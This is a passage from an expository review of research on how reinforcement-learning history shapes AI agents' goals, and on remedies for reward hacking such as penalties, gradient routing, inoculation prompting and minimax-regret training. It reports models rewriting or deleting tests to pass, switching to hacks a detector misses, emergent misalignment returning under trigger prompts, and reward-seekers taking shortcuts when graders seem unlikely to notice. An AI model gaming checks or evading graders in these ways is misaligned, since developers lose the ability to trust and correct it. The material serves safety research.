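where $\phi$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. The table $S$ determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far the change spills over to others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probabilities of reaching $a$, $b$ or neither are proportional to $e^{v_a}$, $e^{v_b}$ and 1.

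The next step is to simulate the training. For a stage with goal $g$ and no distractor, the method adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent to increase

$$J=P(g)+\tau\,h(P(g)),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$P(g)$ is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object. The entropy $h$ is highest at 50%, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets the strength of this effect. The $w$ reached after 100 steps of ascent is the starting point for the next stage.

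Finally, the method adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the initial value of $w$ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities. These settings amount to 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

$J$ is highest when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so each stage moves the goal's value to 1.43, at which the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. The value of any other object or feature $x$ changes at the same time:

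$$\Delta v_x=\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g\Big)\frac{K(x,g)}{K(g,g)}$$

$K$, the product of $S$ and its transpose, measures how similar two things are with respect to the network's learning.

With the fitted settings, a red cross has a value of −1.38 before training, so the first stage has to raise it by 2.82. Two thirds of the rise goes to "cross" and one third to "red". If the agent has already trained on red diamonds, the red cross starts its stage at −0.04, because "red" has already gained value. Only 1.47 remains to be gained, and "cross" gets two thirds of this smaller amount:

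| Simulated training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

With these values, the model predicts that in a maze containing both a red cross and a red diamond, an agent will prefer the goal it trained on first to the one it trained on most recently. An agent trained on the diamond first should choose the diamond in 61% of the episodes in which it reaches either goal. An agent trained on the cross first should choose the cross in 73% of such episodes.

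Geometrically, the settings of $w$ that give a goal a value of 1.43 form a hyperplane, a flat surface in ten-dimensional space. Each stage moves $w$ by the shortest route to the hyperplane for its goal. This changes $w$ in only one direction, so the agent keeps much of what it learned earlier. The order of two goals makes no difference if their directions are at right angles, because the second move doesn't disturb the first, but it does affect the end point if the directions point partly the same way, as they do for two red objects.

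### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young compared the method with simpler versions of itself. The table shows the average divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better:

| Version | Fitted to and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
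| No spillover between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No method that adds up feature values could do better than 0.125 on the full set, so the fit is close to the limit for this kind of model. The model's accuracy barely changed when the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories. When an agent had a clear preference, the full method predicted the right object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% counting only episodes in which the agent reached an object.

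The two-stage test is harder because the fitting data didn't show what a second stage does. The method also worked when distractors were present, after being fitted to agents trained without them.

A forecast based only on the last training stage is much worse, so the earlier history clearly matters. But the order of the stages accounts for little of the overall variation, as Brown and Young acknowledge. One reason may be that order matters mainly when two different goals share a feature, which is true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors. Order mattered more in the two-stage test, where ignoring it raised the error from 0.185 to 0.202.

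### Lawful behaviour that the objective does not determine

In training on red crosses, an agent that seeks red things gets as much reward as one that seeks crosses, just as "go right" and "get the coin" get the same reward in the original corridor. The reward therefore can't explain why the agent mostly went for crosses, but the agents' histories and the network's biases largely can. Behaviour that the objective doesn't determine need not be arbitrary.

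These results partly support shard theory, since early reinforcement left lasting preferences and agents kept several of them at once. But the theory also implies that a cue with no relevant history of reinforcement should have no special effect, whereas here training on one feature sometimes changed the value of another. In the fitted model, training on red diamonds lowers the value of "cross" from −0.27 to −0.71. Forecasting behaviour therefore requires knowing which features the network treats as similar, as well as what earned reward. The experiment provides no evidence about reward-seeking, because the agents never observed their rewards.

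These forecasts also require a lot of prior knowledge. The table $S$ came from watching hundreds of agents in the test mazes, so the method predicts a new agent's behaviour from that of similar agents. Brown and Young designed the objects and could list every colour and shape beforehand. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which also starts reinforcement learning with preferences and associations from pretraining. The experiments covered one type of network, one algorithm and at most two stages, with one random seed per training history.

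### Whether training finds the behaviour at all

Latent policy gradients assume that the agent will find its goal. This assumption is reasonable in a small maze with one object, but in a harder task the rewarded behaviour may never occur during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles.

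In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five unless the lock has changed. The lock has changed in 5% of cases, and then only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. One failure with the key is probably bad luck, but after two the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so the hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote all the pretraining games, so they could control how often a model had seen anyone switch tools after two failures. They then trained the models with GRPO.

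When switching was rare in the pretraining games, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in the test, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, so it was never rewarded for switching there, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers infer that it had learned a general skill of switching after failures, which carried over to that obstacle.

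With GRPO, a group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. If a single attempt on a changed lock does so with probability $q$, the chance for a group of $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Suppose $q$ is 2% and the run has 102,400 attempts. Groups of 4 would cover 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with changed locks, and about 99 groups should contain a winning switch. Groups of 256 would cover only 400 problems, about 20 of them with changed locks, so at most about 20 groups could contain a winning switch.

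The expected number of successful groups, which the researchers computed before training, predicted well which runs would learn the switch. The chance of learning it was one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, about even with 35 and nine in ten with 80. In one test, they gave 20 runs four or eight times the usual budget to learn a switch that no run had learned before. The predicted number of successes was 15.1 and the actual number was 15, but the researchers fitted the prediction curve to all 400 of their runs, apparently including these 20.

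The count was less accurate when models saw the same problems repeatedly. When each problem was shown 32 or 64 times, all ten runs learned to switch, but the count predicted that about six would. A model's chance of success on a repeated problem rises as it practises, and the count uses only its chance at the start. Runs with identical settings can also end differently near the threshold, so even a good count can give only the probability that a run will learn to switch. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and training settings. The researchers could not yet test the method on a real pretrained model because the one they tried didn't play whole games reliably.

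### Forecasting side effects in language models

Without a list of features, researchers have tried other ways to predict what training will do to a pretrained model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show one of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured how the other traits changed. They used either fine-tuning on 50 examples or GRPO with an AI judge's score for the trait as the reward. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and observed side effects, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation:

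| Basis for the forecast | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| The same model with an instruction to show the trait | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| The reverse effect (training on B changes A, so training on A should change B) | 0.18 | 0.56 |

For fine-tuning, forecasts based on general understanding did worse than the first two methods in the table but better than the reverse effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of about 0.35, a forecast based on how traits go together in people reached 0.32, and the models' forecasts about themselves reached 0.24. Some of the failures matter for safety. For example, fine-tuning on cooperation made the models less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests, although human psychology suggests that cooperation goes with agreeableness.

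As in the mazes, the best forecasts came from seeing what the same training had done to similar networks. The side effects depended on the training method as well as the trait, since those of GRPO and fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42. The GRPO runs lasted at most 15 updates, so they are weak evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked the narrower question of whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will noticeably increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. They scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. A system that combined an AI's reading of the dataset with past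 failure rates and the model's existing tendencies scored 0.801 on models and datasets not used to build it.

That result is encouraging for fine-tuning, but Chen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Prediction is harder in online reinforcement learning because most of the data is generated during training, so a forecaster can't read it beforehand as they could a fixed dataset.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to the similarity measure in the maze study. The researchers fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance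 and maliciousness across 12 settings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. They also found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice, a difference that a prediction based only on the topics in the data would have missed.

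Other forecasts get the direction right but the size wrong. For one unintended behaviour, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted a rate of 23.20% before fine-tuning, but the actual rate afterwards was 63.40%. Random variation between training runs may limit any such forecast. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 openly available models became misaligned consistently across random seeds.

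### Models that behave alike but have different histories

Early training can also affect how language models behave after later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining text included positive portrayals of AI remained more aligned than baseline models after identical later training. Such effects may not be visible in a model's current behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of the same partly trained model, one that finished pretraining on general web text and one that finished on safety data. After identical fine-tuning, the two versions matched on instruction-following, refusals and general ability, but the same further training changed them in different ways.

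In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with political opinions. They trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in up to three stages. Some models favoured Republican answers after two stages. In these models, an intervention called Override, applied while the model was answering, changed 10% of answers if the model had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% if it had already favoured Republican answers. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers grouped together models with somewhat different final preferences.

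Liu and colleagues also found that the order of GRPO and another training method changed the result. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that such effects occur because an earlier stage changes both the model's parameters and the data that a later online stage trains on. In its experiments, models with equal accuracy responded very differently to later reinforcement learning.

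The maze simulation carries the values from one stage to the next, but it assumes that every agent meets its new goal in the same way, whatever it learned before. A similar simulation of a language model would also have to predict which solutions the model will try at each stage.

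## What developers can change, and how reliably

Even when developers can't predict exactly what training will produce, they can change the reward, the training environments, the instructions and the texts a model learns from. Changing each of these has worked in some experiments, but it is harder to know whether the effects carry over to situations that nobody tested.

### Correcting the reward

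The simplest remedy for a hack is to stop rewarding it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested this in an arithmetic game where a language model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. It gets a reward of 1 if the test passes, whether it solved the problem or rewrote the test. A version of Qwen2.5-7B first trained on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which were hacks, ended up hacking in 96% of its attempts.

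The researchers then subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for every hack. Hacking fell below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests also fell, from 38% to 15%, as the penalty increased. Removing the hacks from the earlier fine-tuning data worked even better. It kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without hacking.

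The penalty could work this well because every hack in the game changes a file, so a program can catch them all by comparing the files with the originals. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a version of the game whose detector caught only one hack, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. When they penalised that hack, Qwen3-8B stopped using it, but in about 26% of attempts it deleted the check that stops it from using a number twice. A developer relying on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer hacked. Larger and smaller penalties had much the same effect.

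One of their smaller experiments shows why. A model answers simple questions and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus an unintended 0.1 for words such as "actually" and "indeed". A detector is used to penalise these words, but it misses "indeed". "A banana is indeed yellow" therefore still earns 1.1, while the plain answer earns 1, so training favours "indeed".

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector to choose which parameters each attempt updates, without changing the attempt's reward. They add two small sets of neurons to the model. Ordinary attempts update both sets, but flagged attempts update only one, which the developers remove after training. In the arithmetic game, with both sets in place, the model used the known hack in up to 38% of attempts. After the removal, it hardly hacked, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When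 every attempt updated both sets, removing one still left the model hacking in about 22% of attempts.

Hacks that the detector couldn't detect never became common in this game, probably because the known hack already earned full reward and others could add little. The method can fail if undetected hacks have too little in common with detected ones, and removing the neurons can also remove useful skills. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with up to eight billion parameters and single-turn tasks.

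Even a reward without loopholes can't distinguish between goals that always coincide in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Every rewarded object in training had been both yellow and a line, so changing the size of the reward could not have taught the agent which feature mattered.

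### Breaking the coincidence

To separate two goals, training has to include situations where they earn different rewards. In the corridor, this means moving the coin. If the coin lies on a random free square in a share $q$ of levels, "go right" misses it in four ninths of those levels and earns an average of

$$10-\frac{40}{9}\,q$$

| Share of levels with the coin on a random square | Average return of "go right" | Chance that 100 levels include at least one miss |
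|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.996 | 4% |
| 1% | 9.96 | 36% |
| 2% | 9.91 | 59% |
| 10% | 9.56 | 99% |

Whether such a small loss matters depends on how close training comes to the best possible return. If training stops within 1% of it, the agent can keep the "go right" heuristic unless the coin is on a random square in more than 2.25% of levels. If training stops within 5%, that threshold is 11.25%. To unlearn the heuristic, the agent also has to find the misplaced coin sometimes, which is unlikely once it nearly always steps right.

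Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose reward. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average return is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If distinguishing levels make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of training, at least one acceptable policy will pursue the proxy goal after deployment. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a policy, because that also depends on what the network learns most easily.

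The researchers then varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in a corner. Agents given ordinary training headed for the corner unless the cheese had been elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In the second game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough. The third game rewards opening chests, which requires keys. Agents trained with few keys and many chests kept collecting unnecessary keys when keys were plentiful, unless keys had also been plentiful in about 10% of training levels.

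In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement. Thresholds that differ this much between simple games give little guidance for a new task. How far the reward moves also matters. Shah and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in new levels. But when Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region of their maze where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

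### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Designers can add distinguishing levels by hand only if they have noticed the coincidence. Minimax-regret training tries to find these levels automatically. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

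A second program, called the adversary, chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. In the corridor, "go right" has a regret of 0 when the coin is on square 10 and a regret of 10 when it is on square 2. So the adversary keeps choosing levels like the second, however rare they were in the original training set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average return will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any later mix of the same levels.

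Real adversaries only approximate this. Prioritised level replay keeps a store of levels that seem to have high regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL succeeded in all three games, even at 0.001%, when the researchers gave it the exact best return for every level. In further tests, it could succeed starting with no distinguishing levels, provided its changes could create them.

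Outside simple games, developers usually can't calculate the best possible return in a level, so practical methods use the highest return the agent has had there instead. Suppose the corridor agent has never reached the coin on square 2. Its highest and current returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 10. The adversary then has no reason to choose the level. Something similar probably happened in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that identifies difficult levels more reliably, with the clearest gains in larger environments. Its aim was good performance in unfamiliar levels, which is not quite the same as getting the agent to pursue the right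 goal.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary picks, where designers are least likely to have checked it. Minimax regret does not discourage reward-seeking either, because an agent that does whatever earns reward has low regret in every level, including those where the reward is wrong.

### Permitting the behaviour during training

If developers can't remove a flawed reward, they can change what the model learns from it. A model rewarded for hacking a test may learn to ignore what users want, as well as how to hack. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the hack, then leave it out when people use the model. Hacking in training then counts as following instructions. In their reverse-inoculation test, Yudelson and Ivanov forbade the hacks but still rewarded them.

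In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on four datasets that each taught a useful skill and an unwanted habit. One dataset contained only programming solutions that hacked their tests, yet two of the four inoculation prompts tried on it produced a model that wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. The more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted habit before training, the better it usually worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the settings where the researchers could test this. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the flattery experiment, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made a prompt much less effective.

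In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. In a simple choice between two languages, a fine-tuning step on a Spanish answer raises the log-odds of Spanish in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 95%, that increase shrinks to about a twentieth of its size.

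Results from online reinforcement learning are mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation substantially reduced the broader misalignment that came with hacking in their production training. Khalifa and colleagues nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but the model became worse at the real task early in training and only partly recovered. Ward and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which inoculation reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Golechha and colleagues trained a smaller model with six different instructions. It learned to hack under all of them, and misalignment on two of the tests was highest with the inoculation prompts. They ran each instruction only once, so these results may be due to chance, but they don't confirm Anthropic's.

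The main weakness of inoculation is that a cue can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called the code malicious. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same system prompt had no such effect on the original model.

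In another of their experiments, the training data led models to call themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question had a particular format. When training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, as an inoculation, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt, and some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

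Training on the model's own answers, which is closer to online reinforcement learning, helped GPT-4.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

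Other researchers have found similar triggers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), telling a model that it was in quarantine raised its misalignment on one set of tests from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similar wording did. Developers might therefore be able to search for dangerous prompts by comparing activations, although the study covered only two behaviours in one family of models.

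Several papers propose ways to narrow the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait and gives the clean examples various other prompts, including ones with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a removable set of parameters, partly because prompts often fail to bring out the trait. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so that a model can learn how its behaviour should change under stronger oversight. The paper tests this in only two small experiments.

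Inoculation deliberately teaches the model a context-bound heuristic, "hack when the prompt allows it". It works to the extent that the model's distinction between prompts that allow hacking and prompts that don't matches the developers' own.

### Teaching values and reasons

Developers can also try to teach a model the reasons for the behavior they want, hoping it will apply them in situations that no specific rule covers. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document describing how it should act. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for its guidance, whereas the previous one listed separate principles.

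The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026). The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models behaved when they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. On one such test, misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases much like the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

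Those models had learned something like "go right, unless the coin is on square 2". Giving advice looks less like the test, so a model that improves at both is more likely to have learned something the two have in common. The model may still have learned only how a good AI behaves in stories. The result also comes from a few experiments.

Jack Lindsey's assessment for Anthropic's interpretability team is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, since some kinds of training can generalise well while most do not. But developers can't assume that training has generalised just because it was about values.

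Reinforcement learning on flawed tasks may also work against these lessons, as it did when the faulty test for 2 + 2 rewarded a special case more than correct code. Early preferences survived later training in the coloured-shape mazes, but that is weak evidence about whether a language model's values would survive a long training run that rewards violating them.

### Preference training in a video game

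When designers can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, they can base the reward on comparisons between attempts. Jelley, Cao and colleagues applied this in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) to Bleeding Edge, a 3D console game in which each player starts on an island with three jumppads that lead to the main map. They wanted an agent that always used one particular pad.

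Their agent first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, and then reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts. Fine-tuning on 300 good runs raised this to 89%, with successes spread fairly evenly over the three pads. The researchers then trained a reward model to score runs, using comparisons between pairs of runs and the same kind of formula that described the maze agents' preferences. A program made the comparisons, ranking runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad or none. When the reward model started from the agent's network, about 100 comparisons were enough for it to agree with the program on over 90% of new pairs.

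After about a day of online training with these rewards, the agent consistently went to the left pad. When the researchers chose the right pad instead, success stalled at around 40%. The two tasks looked equally difficult, but the agent started half of all episodes on the right-hand side of the island and almost never went to the right pad from there. Only 1% of its successful runs to that pad had started on that side, so there was very little for the new reward to reinforce. The researchers solved the problem by first fine-tuning the agent on the top 20% of its runs, as scored by the reward model.

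This is good evidence that a preference can steer an agent, and that a designer may also have to supply examples of the preferred behaviour. It doesn't show what the agent learned to prefer, because the map never changed, so an agent that had learned a route would have done as well as one that looked for the left-hand pad. The preferences were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's.

Later agents that see and act have had related problems. Some screen-operating agents never try the right button. The FrozenLake agents produced a false sentence about the gift, and the language model acting as judge accepted it.

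### Is an agent with many rules or a reward-seeker easier to control?

An agent that relies on many heuristics may need many corrections, and a developer has to find each fault first, which can be hard. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When a prompt asked for the same answers formatted as Python code, 25% were misaligned. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

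After further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers much less often. The rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The researchers knew which prompt to test, but developers who don't could miss the remaining misalignment.

In other ways, heuristics make control easier. A rule does the same thing whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching, so a test in one situation is a fair guide to similar ones. A fault may also affect only the situations that trigger the rule, and developers can sometimes correct it by editing the agent's activations. Editing just one redirected the maze agent. A simple rule gives the agent no reason to hide the fault or resist correction.

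One change of incentive can alter a reward-seeker's behaviour in many situations at once. For example, the late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested mostly kept its promise when it believed graders rewarded honesty, and no developer had to find and correct a separate rule for promises.

However, the incentive works only if the agent expects graders to notice what it does. Suppose an honest solution has an 80% chance of earning a reward of 1. A shortcut always earns 1 unless the grader notices it, which the agent believes will happen with probability $c$, and then brings a penalty of $L$. A pure reward-seeker takes the shortcut when

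$$(1-c)-cL>0.8,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c<\frac{0.2}{1+L}$$

Without a penalty, the agent is deterred from shortcuts only if it expects graders to catch at least 20% of them. A penalty of 3 lowers that threshold to 5%. Grading can be rare, because an ungraded task brings no reward however the agent does it. But no penalty deters the agent from a shortcut that it thinks graders will never notice. And if it is certain that nobody will grade a task, this incentive gives it no reason to do the task well.

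The arithmetic model that switched to an undetected hack behaved as this calculation predicts, but a model that had learned the hack as a habit would have done the same. Developers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that the detector had improved, because only a reward-seeker that believed them would stop without further training.

Reward-seeking therefore gives developers more control over work they can check, as long as the agent believes what they tell it about how its work is graded. For work they can't check, an agent with well-tested habits is probably safer if the new situations resemble the ones in the tests. Current models seem to combine reward-seeking with learned habits, so developers need to vary both the situation and the model's beliefs about its graders when they test it. Varying only one would miss failures that depend on the other.

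| Means of control | What it changes | Strongest result | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Which behaviour pays | Hacking fell from 96% to below 20% when a program could catch every hack | The model moves to hacks the detector misses |
| Gradient routing | Which parameters learn from flagged attempts | Almost no hacking after removal of those parameters | Undetected hacks may differ too much from detected ones, and useful skills can disappear |
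| Varied environments | Which goals coincide in training | 1–10% of distinguishing levels was enough in small mazes | Designers have to notice the coincidence |
| Minimax regret | How often the agent meets its worst levels | 0.001% was enough when the best return was known | Poor regret estimates, wrong rewards in rare levels |
| Inoculation prompting | What rewarded misbehaviour teaches | Large reductions in unwanted habits after fine-tuning | The habits can return under related prompts |
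| Values and reasons | How the model understands good behaviour | Almost no misbehaviour on one test unlike the training | Often carries over only to narrow contexts |
| Preference training | Which of several behaviours pays | A game agent reliably chose one jumppad | The agent must already try the preferred behaviour sometimes |

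## When the tasks and the agent keep changing

Developers usually test a correction on a finished agent, in situations they have chosen. In open-ended training, both the agent and its tasks keep changing, and each affects the other. Suppose a program builds new levels for the corridor agent and uses only those that the agent solves some of the time. Once the agent can get past one obstacle, the program adds a second, and training on the new levels changes the agent again. Developers may therefore learn little about the current agent from tests they ran a week earlier.

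### Open-endedness and the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products remain both novel and learnable. The products might be game levels, scientific ideas or successive versions of an agent. The observer uses the first $t$ products to predict a later one, product $T$, with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The products are novel if

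$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, there is always a less predictable product still to come. The products are learnable if

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Seeing more products improves an observer's predictions of later ones. For example, an observer who has seen ten levels might have an expected error of 3 for level 20 and 6 for level 50. After seeing 40 levels, the observer might have an expected error of only 2 for level 50.

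A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays novel but isn't learnable, since the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse.

By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can learn the dataset's patterns. An open-ended task doesn't guarantee an open-ended system either. For example, an agent that settles into one routine in Minecraft soon stops producing anything new.

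### Tasks that follow the learner

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind system that generates 3D worlds and games to suit its agents. A goal in XLand combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees its goal but not its reward, and the other players may have conflicting goals.

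Before using a task for training, the system had the agent and a policy that acts at random each play it ten times. It accepted the task only if the random policy did badly and the agent reliably did better but rarely got a high score. Agents trained in populations. Each agent had its own thresholds for these tests, and modified copies of better agents replaced weaker ones. Each new generation also learned from the best agent of the previous one.

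The tasks became harder without a preset schedule. From the third generation onward, the agents faced stronger opponents and more competitive games, with fewer ways to satisfy each goal. When the researchers stopped adapting the tasks to the agent, its score at the tenth percentile of test tasks fell by about 65%. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of test tasks, including every one that a person could solve.

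The agent also acquired habits that its reward doesn't explain. In one test game, it could choose between two spheres, one of which another player wanted. Later versions of the agent increasingly took the one the other player didn't want, although this didn't earn them more reward on average in that game. Stooke and colleagues attribute the change to the shifting mix of training tasks, since the agent had never trained against the opponents in this test. In another test, an agent that couldn't reach a higher floor threw objects around until one landed as a ramp. It may have been looking for a way up, or following a rule such as "when stuck, move things".

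Tests for accepting training tasks, like XLand's, could also leave a wrong goal undetected. In the corridor, an agent that has learned "go right" always gets a coin on square 10, so the system would reject that level as too easy. The agent never gets a coin on square 2, but a random policy sometimes does, so the system would reject that level too. Training would omit the second level, which distinguishes "go right" from "get the coin", whereas minimax-regret training would select it. XLand's agents were probably less vulnerable to this because they received a description of each goal and trained on a great many goals.

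Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty began to level off after about a month of training in AdA, a later agent whose environment had 25 billion possible task variants.

### Rewards that evolve

People still wrote the conditions from which XLand built its goals. In Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, language models write the reward functions themselves, as short Python programs. Each round has four steps:

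1. A new policy trains from scratch on each new reward program.
2. Every policy plays under every reward in the population.
3. A reward and its policy survive only if no other policy does better under that reward and the policy beats random play.
4. A language model called the Planner studies the results, picks up to three surviving rewards as parents and describes a new one. Another, called the Mutator, writes the code.

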